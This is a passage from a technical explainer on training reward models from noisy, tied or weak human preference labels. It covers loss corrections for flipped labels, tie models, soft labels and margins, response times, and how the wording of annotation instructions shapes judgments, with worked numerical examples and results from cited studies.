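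Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by adding a lapse term. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, and assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time:

P(label says A) = 0.9 × P(A over B) + 0.1 × 0.5

If annotators are assumed to answer at random 10% of the time, the error rate on obvious pairs is 5%, because half of the random answers are right by luck. The loss on a mislabelled pair then can't exceed −ln(0.05), or about 3, so the model can keep a large reward gap between two clips when one is clearly better. But the 10% assumption may not suit annotators who read two long responses instead of watching two short clips.

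### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

Later methods describe errors as flips, in which the label names the wrong response with probability ε. (A 10% chance of a random answer is the same as an ε of 5%.) Let L(A over B) be the usual penalty, −ln P(A over B), when the label says that A is better. The conservative loss treats every label as only probably right, a technique known as label smoothing:

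conservative loss = (1 − ε) × L(A over B) + ε × L(B over A)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this loss to Mitchell (2023) and propose another, which subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)]/(1 − 2ε)

The subtraction makes the expected loss the same as it would be with error-free labels. If A is better, the label is correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε. In the average of the robust loss over both cases, the L(B over A) terms cancel, and the weight on L(A over B) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

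Take a pair for which A would get 95% of the labels if nobody slipped. With an ε of 0.2, it gets only 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%. Given unlimited data, the different methods would fit these values:

| Method | Fitted probability of A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 77% | 1.21 |
| Conservative loss | 66% | 0.67 |
| Robust loss | 95% | 2.94 |
| Lapse term with ε = 0.2 | 95% | 2.94 |

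The conservative loss makes the shrinkage worse, because it pulls predicted preferences towards 50%, which the label errors already do. It is more useful when data is limited. A neural network can memorise a pair that has only one label, and the ordinary loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens. With ε at 0.2, the conservative loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, so training does not push the gap any wider. The robust loss on a memorised pair falls without limit as the gap grows. It also makes every update larger, including updates from wrong labels, because it adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight between 0 and 1 that the ordinary loss gives each label. This addition is 0.33 when ε is 0.2 and 2 when ε is 0.4.

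Chowdhury and colleagues designed the robust loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model, but the same formula works for reward models. They tested both versions on a model that wrote film reviews, flipping 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the reviews were:

| Training | Clean labels | Ordinary loss | Conservative loss | Robust loss |
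|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The conservative loss helped the reward model but made DPO worse. The conditions suited the robust loss, because the researchers had removed close pairs and added exactly the kind of error it assumes.

Both losses need a value for ε, which a developer can't estimate from single labels. If 77% of labels favour A, ε might be 0.2 and the true probability 95%, or there might be no flips and a true probability of 77%. In the example, a developer who set ε to 0.1 would get a fitted probability of 84%. Setting it to 0.3 would require a probability of 118%, so the fitted gap would grow without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer knows the flip rate. In practice, they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking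 each on labels held back from training.

### Getting the flip rate from a retest

A retest can provide a more direct estimate. If annotators have firm preferences and their errors are independent, the earlier formula for retest agreement becomes:

A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

Solving for the flip rate gives:

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2

The 68% agreement in the three-day retest of chatbot users corresponds to a flip rate (ε) of 20%, but the 95% interval for that agreement (57% to 79%) corresponds to flip rates from 12% to 31%. With 468 repeats and 70% agreement, as in the invented report above, the range would be 15% to 23%.

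Using the 20% directly would also count some errors twice. Agreement across all pairs is low partly because people give inconsistent answers on close ones, which the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for. The lapse rate should be estimated from pairs with an obvious winner. If annotators repeat 90% of their answers on those pairs, ε is about 5%, the same rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

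### New pairs or repeated ones?

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could collect one label each for 30,000 pairs, or three each for 10,000 pairs and take the majority. At an ε of 0.2, the majority is wrong when at least two of the three labels are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

This roughly halves the error rate but uses three times as many labels per pair. Chowdhury and colleagues show that training on labels that are each flipped with probability ε takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as training on clean labels.

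| | Error rate | Value per pair | Value per label | Equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 pairs, one label each | 20% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 10,800 |
| 10,000 pairs, majority of three | 10.4% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 6,270 |

If the inconsistency is pure noise, labelling new pairs is clearly better than relabelling the same ones. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 helps only slightly, raising the value per label from 0.21 to 0.22. These values apply best when the reward model gives both responses a similar chance of being preferred. The advantage of new pairs shrinks on comparisons that the model can already predict almost perfectly.

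Repeat judgments become worthwhile if pairs are expensive to produce. At this flip rate, the two plans break even when producing a pair costs about 1.7 times as much as judging it once. A ratio that high is unlikely for short chatbot responses but plausible for long research reports.

Estimating each pair's choice probability separately also takes too many repeat labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to within ten percentage points takes 81 to 97 labels per pair at 95% confidence, and 28 to 34 at 75% confidence.

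Recommender systems offer a precedent for collecting repeat labels. In *Rate It Again*, Amatriain and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate items a second time and used the new ratings to remove noise from the old ones, which made the recommendations more accurate. They concluded that a second rating is sometimes worth more than a rating of a new item. This is consistent with the calculation above, because a recommender has to predict one person's taste, often from few ratings, so a single error can do more damage than in a reward model trained on many people's labels.

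### What random flips do to a reward model

Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. If p is the probability that a clean label favours A, then:

share of noisy labels for A − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε) × (p − 0.5)

Both sides have the same sign, so the better response still gets most of the labels on average. The fitted gaps do shrink, and large ones shrink the most:

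| Gap without flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.84 |

The order is the same in every column. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and this is enough for picking the best of several outputs. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, because it weighs them against a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so a developer can compensate for uniformly smaller scores by reducing the penalty.

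The argument assumes enough data for the flips to average out. Wu, whose choice blindness experiment showed that people rarely notice a swapped response, also tested the effect of wrong labels in practice by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on up to half of the training pairs. The experiment used 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic and two reward models, based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between the two responses in a pair for the DeBERTa model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the Gemma model.

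By the formula, small reward gaps should halve when 25% of labels are flipped, and a gap of 3 should halve when about 15% are. DeBERTa's result is within that range, while Gemma's gap shrank less than predicted.

Accuracy on held-out pairs changed much less than the gaps:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

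Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged", which is too strong for the 30% condition, where it fell by 4.5 points. Swapping half the labels lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, to chance level, so the 4.5-point fall is about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. The true fall is also larger than the measured one because some test labels are wrong. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the dataset's labels were wrong before any were swapped. At 15%, a measured fall of 4.5 points would mean a true fall of about 6.4.

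*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar decline. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when 25% of the training labels were randomly corrupted.

In Wu's experiment, noise also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Even with half of the labels swapped, which leaves nothing to learn about preferences, the model tended to rank longer responses higher.

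Wu then swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which almost destroyed the reward signal. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is surprising, because a wrong label on an easy pair should affect the scores more. In the ordinary loss, a wrong label has a weight of 0.95 if the true gap is 3, and 0.5 if the responses are equally good. The experiment may exaggerate the harm that unsure annotators do, because it reversed every label on the close pairs, whereas an annotator guessing at random would reverse only about half.

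The last test was best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of several responses. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses, let each reward model pick one, and scored the pick with the model trained on the original labels. That model's own picks beat a random response by 0.335 points, which is probably an overestimate because the same model both picked and scored the responses. The gain vanished when half of the labels were swapped, as expected, since such labels contain no information. Developers can't treat rising scores as evidence that the labels were good, because every model trained on corrupted labels gave its picks higher scores as it chose from more responses, even when those picks were no better than random.

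### When some pairs or annotators are noisier

A single flip rate for the whole dataset is convenient but unrealistic, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026). In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is, and the gap in score. They put this rate into the same formula as a lapse term. If the estimated rate is 50%, the label has no effect on training, and if it is higher, training treats the label as reversed.

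They flipped labels artificially and compared their method with five others. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to those the model gave before preference training.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, best other method | Accuracy, pair-specific method | Win rate, best other method | Win rate, pair-specific method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
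| 20% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 66.6% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |

The pair-specific method's accuracy didn't fall when the flips doubled, which suggests that it had learned to undo the artificial rule. That rule used features such as length and flipped every pair above a threshold, so the errors were far more predictable than human mistakes are likely to be. When Xu and colleagues added no flips and trained a smaller model, the method's win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO. Reversing labels according to length is also risky, because if annotators really do prefer short answers to some questions, the method could mistake that preference for error.

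Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which several people judged each pair. The method infers the true preference for every pair, estimates how often each annotator matches those preferences, and uses these estimates to improve the inferred preferences, repeating until the results settle. Training gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

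The method improved 32 of 36 benchmark results, 15 of them significantly, but most gains were small. With Llama 3 8B and DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen 2.5 7B it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. In one of the largest gains, the model scored 26.1% with the method and 6.1% with ordinary training, but it had scored 36.9% before any preference training.

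Huang and colleagues measure reliability mostly by agreement with other people. An annotator with firm but unusual tastes would get a low score, even if they repeated every answer in a retest. One of the two datasets didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list instead. The method still helped there, so some of its benefit may come from discarding disputed pairs rather than from recognising careless people. It classified about 30% of pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with about 12% under simple averaging.

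Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting annotators by their consistency with themselves across repeats, rewordings and changes of order. Raw retest agreement would be a poor weight because someone who answers by tossing a coin agrees with themselves half the time. Under the flip model, a better weight is 1 − 2ε, which equals √(2A − 1). This gives the coin-tosser a weight of 0 and someone with 68% agreement a weight of 0.6. But with only 50 repeats, the 68% would have a margin of error of 13 points, so the weight could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Moving each person's estimate toward the group average, as Kelley's method does with test scores, would make the weights less noisy.

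## What should reward modelling do if annotators are near-indifferent?

If an annotator finds two responses about equally good, labels that flip are correct data. When ten labels split five to five, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to give both responses the same score, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of labels. If a developer treats the flips as mistakes and takes a majority vote of three labels, every pair gets a winner, and the model learns a difference that the annotator didn't perceive. Even when the annotator is exactly indifferent, the three labels will agree by chance a quarter of the time.

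A reward model can also learn from one label per pair that annotators are near-indifferent, as long as it sees many similar pairs and doesn't memorise individual ones. About half of the labels will favour each side, so the model will give the two responses in such a pair similar scores.

### Two models of ties

A tie button records indifference directly, but the Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a tie. Two older extensions do, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind each. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people can't perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie unless one option seems better by more than a threshold α. If d is the score of A minus the score of B:

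P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − α)))

P(B wins) = 1/(1 + exp(d + α))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Davidson (1970) wanted the odds of A winning rather than B to remain exp(d), as in the Bradley-Terry formula, which is not the case in Rao and Kupper's model. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

P(A wins) = exp(d)/(exp(d) + 1 + 2ν × exp(d/2))

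P(tie) = 2ν × exp(d/2)/(exp(d) + 1 + 2ν × exp(d/2))

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. The table uses Chen and colleagues' settings (α = 1.1 and ν = 1), under which two equally good responses tie half the time.

| Score gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
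| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 67% | 30% | 3% |

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as "gated". One step determines whether there is a winner, and the Bradley-Terry formula then determines which response wins. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends the model to choices among more than two options.

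With ν = 1, Davidson's model gives the same probabilities as halving the score gap, asking a Bradley-Terry annotator twice, and calling the pair a tie if the two answers differ. For a gap of 1, the halved gap gives a 62% chance of choosing A each time, so the answers differ 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 47% of the time, as in the table. Under this interpretation, a flip in a retest means the same as a tie, and the developer can count either as half a win for each response.

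Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if annotators have no tie button and choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. If annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with α = 1.1, a Bradley-Terry model will fit a true gap of 1 as 0.77 and a true gap of 3 as 2.54. Liu, Ge and Zhu call this shrinkage a bias, but it doesn't change the order of the scores. If annotators instead follow Davidson's model with ν = 1, the Bradley-Terry model exactly halves every gap, which a developer can undo by rescaling the scores.

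### Training with ties

The most recent of these experiments, *Beyond Binary Preferences*, uses human labels. It extends Rao and Kupper's idea to several thresholds, so that a small gap in scores means a tie, a larger one means "slightly better", and so on. The model learns the thresholds and the scores together from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which people graded pairs on a seven-level scale. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Among finished reward models with thresholds fitted afterwards, the best came within one level only 49% of the time.

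Earlier experiments used artificial ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, counted a tie as half a win for each response. They trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs, using a larger reward model in place of annotators, and varied the share of ties. The loss in the table is the average penalty when the larger model's probabilities serve as the correct answers. Lower is better, and a model that gave every pair 50% would score 0.69.

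| Share of ties | Llama accuracy | Llama loss | Gemma accuracy | Gemma loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 1.04 | 93.6% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 93.4% | 0.33 | 94.7% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 0.42 | 95.3% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7% | 0.53 | 95.2% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 0.69 |

Including ties in the training data barely changed accuracy but made the models far less overconfident. The Gemma model trained without ties had about nine times the loss of a model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Models trained only on ties learned nothing, since giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

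Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that the Rao-Kupper model is unnecessary because it adds a parameter and a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. The two-answer interpretation supports them in one case, since counting a tie as half a win each is equivalent to Davidson's model with ν = 1, apart from the scale of the scores.

Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to identify ties among more than 160,000 pairs from Anthropic. They then trained chatbots with ordinary DPO and with a version based on the Rao-Kupper model. The advantage of the Rao-Kupper version grew with the share of ties in the training data. This is unsurprising because ordinary DPO had to learn a winner even for tied pairs.

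Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the trained model's translations worse. With either tie model, adding them did not reduce translation quality, and the trained model stayed closer to the original one. The results for summaries were similar.

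Models trained only on clear pairs did badly on new ties, usually giving one of the two translations a probability close to 100% of being preferred. In one setting, the standard deviation of their score gaps on tied pairs was 13.2, while their average gap on clear pairs was 8.2. With the Rao-Kupper model, these figures were 1.3 and 2.9.

Models that treat ties as a separate outcome don't always fit best. When *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared algorithms across many datasets, Davidson's model, which is of this kind, fitted the results significantly worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side. The comparison may have been unfair to Davidson's model if it had to predict ties as well as winners.

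### Four treatments of a weak preference

Developers can discard weak preferences, treat them as ties, replace them with soft labels from repeated answers, or adjust the training for the preference strength that annotators report. A soft label is the fraction of answers that favour an option, so if someone picks A three times out of five, the soft label for A is 0.6.

Meta used stated strength to train the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023. It subtracted a margin m from the score gap before calculating the loss:

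loss = −ln(1/(1 + exp(−(d − m))))

One version of the margin loss set the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta treated the top two levels as the same for Llama 3 and discarded pairs at the other levels.

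Suppose annotators choose A 60% of the time on a certain kind of pair, and always call their choice "slightly better". With unlimited data, the treatments would give these results:

| Treatment | Fitted probability of A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Depends on other pairs | Depends on other pairs |
| Turn into ties | 50% | 0 |
| Soft labels from repeated answers | 60% | 0.41 |
| Margin of 1 | 68% | 0.73 |
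| Loss multiplied by 1 | 60% | 0.41 |

A model is well calibrated if annotators choose A on about 60% of the pairs for which it predicts 60%. Soft labels achieve this in the example, while ties erase the slight lean toward A and the margin exaggerates it. Margins distort clear preferences even more. If 95% of annotators call A "significantly better" and the other 5% say the same of B, a margin of 3 raises the fitted probability from 95% to 99.7%.

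Multiplying the loss by preference strength is harmless if every label on a pair has the same strength, but it can reverse a majority when strengths differ. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better, 40% find B significantly better, and a "significantly better" label has three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. B's labels then have twice the total weight of A's, so the reward model will favour B. The developer may want this, but the score no longer predicts which response most people will choose.

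The argument for discarding close pairs is that a single label on one is a poor guide to the true probability that one response is preferred. Lin and colleagues used a first reward model to estimate the gap for each pair, then trained a new model on only the pairs with large gaps. They report better chatbots and higher "calibrated accuracy". But calibrated accuracy is the average of 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), the model's own estimate of how often it is right, so training on clear pairs could raise it even if the model was right no more often. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which kept only "much better" judgments, likewise can't show how its model handles close cases.

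Soft labels are better for calibration, at least when they reflect disagreement between people. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that soft labels produced smaller score gaps than ordinary labels. Training on ordinary labels tended to improve accuracy moderately but worsen calibration.

Repeated answers are expensive, though. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), AI judges trained on one label for each of 50,000 prompts did better than judges trained on ten labels for each of 5,000. The training methods also differed, so this is only weak evidence that labelling more prompts helps more than collecting more labels per prompt.

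*Beyond Binary Preferences* compared several treatments on the same human labels, using three base models and two datasets. These are the averages over all six combinations:

| Treatment | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Multiplied loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds (symmetric) | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned thresholds had the highest average but beat all three alternatives in only seven of the 12 individual comparisons. Soft labels had the lowest average but came first on RewardBench for one base model. The soft labels were fixed values for each stated preference strength, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", so the experiment doesn't show how well soft labels based on repeated answers would work.

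The learned thresholds reduced the number of ranking mistakes from 433 to 282 and also appeared to make them much less severe. When the reward model ranked a pair wrongly, its two scores differed by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The drop in the number of mistakes is more convincing, because the two models may use different scales. Dividing every Bradley-Terry score by eight would reduce that model's average gap to about 0.5 without correcting any mistakes.

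### When annotators can't rank the responses

A tie is the wrong label for two responses that the annotator can't rank. Suppose response A gets 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, B gets 4 and 8, and the annotator can't say which is better. If the developer records a tie, a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of these qualities will learn that one point of accuracy is worth one point of warmth, which the annotator never agreed to. It will then rank A first as soon as A becomes slightly more accurate.

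One alternative is to train a separate score for each quality. Annotators then have to judge every pair once for each quality, and a developer who wants to train a chatbot on the scores still has to decide how to combine them. One advantage is that the developer makes the trade-off between qualities explicitly.

Another option is to train several reward models and measure how many favour each response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained eight, aiming for the share of models favouring a response to match the share of annotators who did. The eight matched the annotators' split more closely than any single model that always favours the majority's choice could. This baseline is weak, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split. However, the eight models can represent different ways of judging the same pair, which a single score cannot,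 though this requires training and running all eight.

A reward model can also give each response a range of scores instead of a single score. If the ranges for two responses overlap a lot, the model's prediction of which is better is uncertain. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* found that adding a measure of spread wasn't enough, because the spread remained strongly correlated with the score, and separating the two required extra, coarse labels.

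Finally, the model can abstain when the gap between two responses is small. With *WildReward* (2026), a reward model trained on real conversations, ignoring gaps below 0.2 raised accuracy to 87% but kept only about half of the predictions. A developer choosing between two finished responses could send the remaining cases to a person. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output, so abstaining would leave many outputs without one.

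### Can response times show which preferences are weak?

Response times might identify close pairs without any extra questions. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the running-tally model of choice, with an upper limit of a for option A and a lower limit of −a for option B. If d is now the difference in value and random noise has a standard size:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2ad))

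average decision time = a × (2P(A) − 1)/d

With a = 1, and time in arbitrary units, this gives:

| Difference in value | Choices for A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When the difference rises from 2 to 3, choices hardly change but decisions become about 30% faster. When it rises from 0 to 0.5, choices change a lot but response times change very little. Response times are therefore most useful for telling strong preferences from very strong ones. A slow answer can still suggest that a pair is close, but it can't show which response is slightly better.

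Later papers apply the idea more widely. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version that becomes the Bradley-Terry model if the times are ignored, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) covers other models of decision-making. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming an exact formula by ranking each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest and training the model to give faster choices larger gaps. Comparing times only within one annotator prevents slow readers from looking indifferent. In simulations, the method matched Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. However, the response times were also simulated, and the test on language models used agreement between annotators instead of time.

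*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) used real response times from people choosing between a smaller sum today and $10 later. Its estimates of the group's average preferences were closer to the target than Bradley-Terry estimates at nearly every sample size. But those people only had to consider two sums and a delay. The 2024 model assumes that the time a person needs to take in the question is fixed, which is unrealistic for chatbot responses of very different lengths.

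### Does a tie button make annotators lazy?

An annotator who doesn't want to read the outputs can click "tie", as developers may worry, but can also pick a side at random. If a tie counts as half a win for each output, both pull the scores together equally on average, and ties add less random variation.

A tie button makes the data worse if annotators use it to skip responses they would otherwise have read. Suppose annotators prefer A 90% of the time, but mark a random tenth of comparisons as ties to save effort. If a tie counts as half a win, A's share falls to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8.

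The evidence on how people use the tie button is indirect. Ties made up 18% of judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and 17% of comparisons in the 2010 translation rankings, although the first figure excludes people who failed attention checks. Neither figure suggests that most annotators used ties to avoid work, but some could have.

Annotators may also differ in how close two responses have to be before they call a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to find ties in the same dataset, and one marked 847 pairs while the other marked 3,553. A developer could fit a separate Rao-Kupper threshold for each human annotator, and include some pairs with an obvious winner to distinguish people who call ties readily from people who aren't trying. To test more directly whether a tie button reduces effort, the developer could give it to a random half of the annotators and see whether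 they make more mistakes on the obvious pairs.

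## What should reward modelling do if judgments are constructed when asked?

Suppose a developer writes two versions of the instructions for annotators. Both list the same criteria, but one starts with accuracy and the other with tone. For the same pair of responses, 70% of annotators choose response A under the accuracy-first version and 40% under the tone-first version.

A developer who uses only the accuracy-first version will estimate the 70% more precisely with more labels, but will learn nothing about the 40%. The 95% interval for the 70% runs from 61% to 79% with 100 labels, and from 69% to 71% with 10,000.

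Suppose half of all equivalent wordings give 70% and the other half give 40%, so the average is 55%. If the developer picks wordings at random and divides the labels evenly among them, the typical error in estimating that average is:

typical error = √(0.15²/number of wordings + 0.225/number of labels)

Here 0.15 is how far each wording is from the average, and 0.225 is the average variance of a single label under one wording.

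| Labels | 1 wording | 4 wordings | 25 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.7 points | 8.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 15.1 points | 7.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 15.0 points | 7.5 points | 3.0 points |

A hundred labels spread over 25 wordings give a better estimate than 10,000 labels from one wording. Labelling new pairs with the same wording doesn't help either, though it is the best use of money if the inconsistency is noise. If the wording makes annotators favour accuracy on one pair, it will probably do so on similar pairs, and the reward model will learn that emphasis.

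Accuracy on held-out labels won't reveal whether a reward model depends on the question format if those labels were collected in the same format as the training data. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings of single responses and another on its choices between pairs, then used each to pick the best of several outputs from a small chatbot. When people evaluated the picks by choosing between responses, the choice-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the choice-trained model's gain was 4 points and the rating-trained model's was 5. The models are old and the 1-point difference is small, but the choice-trained model's lead of about 6 points disappeared when the evaluation format changed.

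### Helping people build a preference

Economists faced this problem before AI developers did. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that people care strongly about lakes and clean air but don't have a price for them in mind. They wanted survey designers to work like architects, helping people build a value they could defend, rather than like archaeologists digging for an existing one.

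In one of their examples, people judged how serious a death from various causes was for society by comparing it with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost the same answers. They rated a death from alcohol 0.91 and 0.89 times as serious as the standard loss, respectively, so the implied dollar values differed by a factor of about 100. Across 34 causes of death, though, the two groups' answers correlated at 0.94. People had fairly firm views about which deaths were worse but almost none about how many dollars each was equivalent to. Comparing chatbot responses may likewise be easier than scoring them from 0 to 100, although comparisons can shift too, as they did with the accuracy-first and tone-first instructions.

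Gregory and colleagues set out five standards for a defensible survey. They were writing about environmental damage, but each standard has a counterpart in annotation:

| Standard | Possible annotation practice |
|---|---|
| Cover all the aspects people care about | Ask users and annotators what matters before writing the criteria, then collect a judgment on each |
| Minimise refusals to answer | Provide separate buttons for "tie" and "I can't decide" |
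| Exclude irrelevant considerations | Hide which model wrote each response |
| Separate facts from values | Check factual claims first and show annotators the results |
| Ask the right question | Ask which response serves the user better, if that is what the developer needs to know |

The fourth practice may prevent the most trouble. An annotator who has to guess whether a medical claim is true may fall back on how confident it sounds. Once the facts are settled, the annotator only has to decide how much a factual error matters compared with, say, a cold tone.

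In the proposed procedure, analysts list the attributes that matter to the people affected, ask those people to score and weight each one, add up the weighted scores, and test how much the total depends on the weights. They also check for contradictions. For example, someone who says that accuracy matters twice as much as warmth, and warmth four times as much as brevity, should agree that accuracy matters eight times as much as brevity.

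In the earlier example, response A got 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and response B got 4 and 8. If accuracy has twice the weight of warmth, A scores 20 and B scores 16. The last step would show that A stays ahead as long as accuracy has the larger weight, so the group doesn't have to agree on how much larger.

This procedure takes a lot of time per person. Gregory and colleagues envisaged three to ten groups of three to seven people, chosen to cover different interests, instead of a survey of hundreds or thousands. As far as they knew, nobody had yet used it for contingent valuation. A developer could not run it on 100,000 pairs, but could use it to set the criteria and weights that ordinary annotators then apply.

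*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposed a "building code" for eliciting such preferences and argued that its rules should depend on the purpose. If the aim is to predict what people will choose, an annotation task should resemble the situation in which they will do so. A developer who wants to know which reply a hurried user will like could ask annotators to judge quickly. If the aim is to design a good medical assistant, slow judgments with checked facts are more suitable.

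Even a warm-up exercise can influence the result. In another experiment, Payne, Schkade and others asked people to value five environmental programmes one after another. People offered much more for a programme when it came first, which suggests that valuing something else first makes them think harder about alternatives and budgets. But they offered more for the last three programmes if they had started with oil spills, which they valued most, than with red wolves, which they valued least. Annotators should therefore practise on a few pairs before their labels count, and different annotators should start with different pairs.

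### Recording the wording and training on it

Better instructions won't remove every influence, so the developer should save the version of the instructions, the order of the responses, the layout and the preceding item with each label. The reward model can then take this context, c, as an input:

P(A over B in context c) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d + s_c)))

Here d is the part of the score gap that the versions share, and s_c is the shift that context c causes. In the example, the gap is 0.85 under the accuracy-first version and −0.41 under the tone-first version, so d is 0.22 and the shifts are +0.63 and −0.63. The shift has to depend on the responses, for example on how accurate each one is, because the same amount added to both scores would cancel out.

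The developer needs to assign the versions at random. If one team of annotators used the accuracy-first version and another the tone-first version, the model couldn't separate the effect of the wording from a difference between the teams. The developer also has to decide which context to use after training, since users don't see annotation instructions. Setting the shift to zero gives the shared score, but the accuracy-first context might suit an assistant for accountants.

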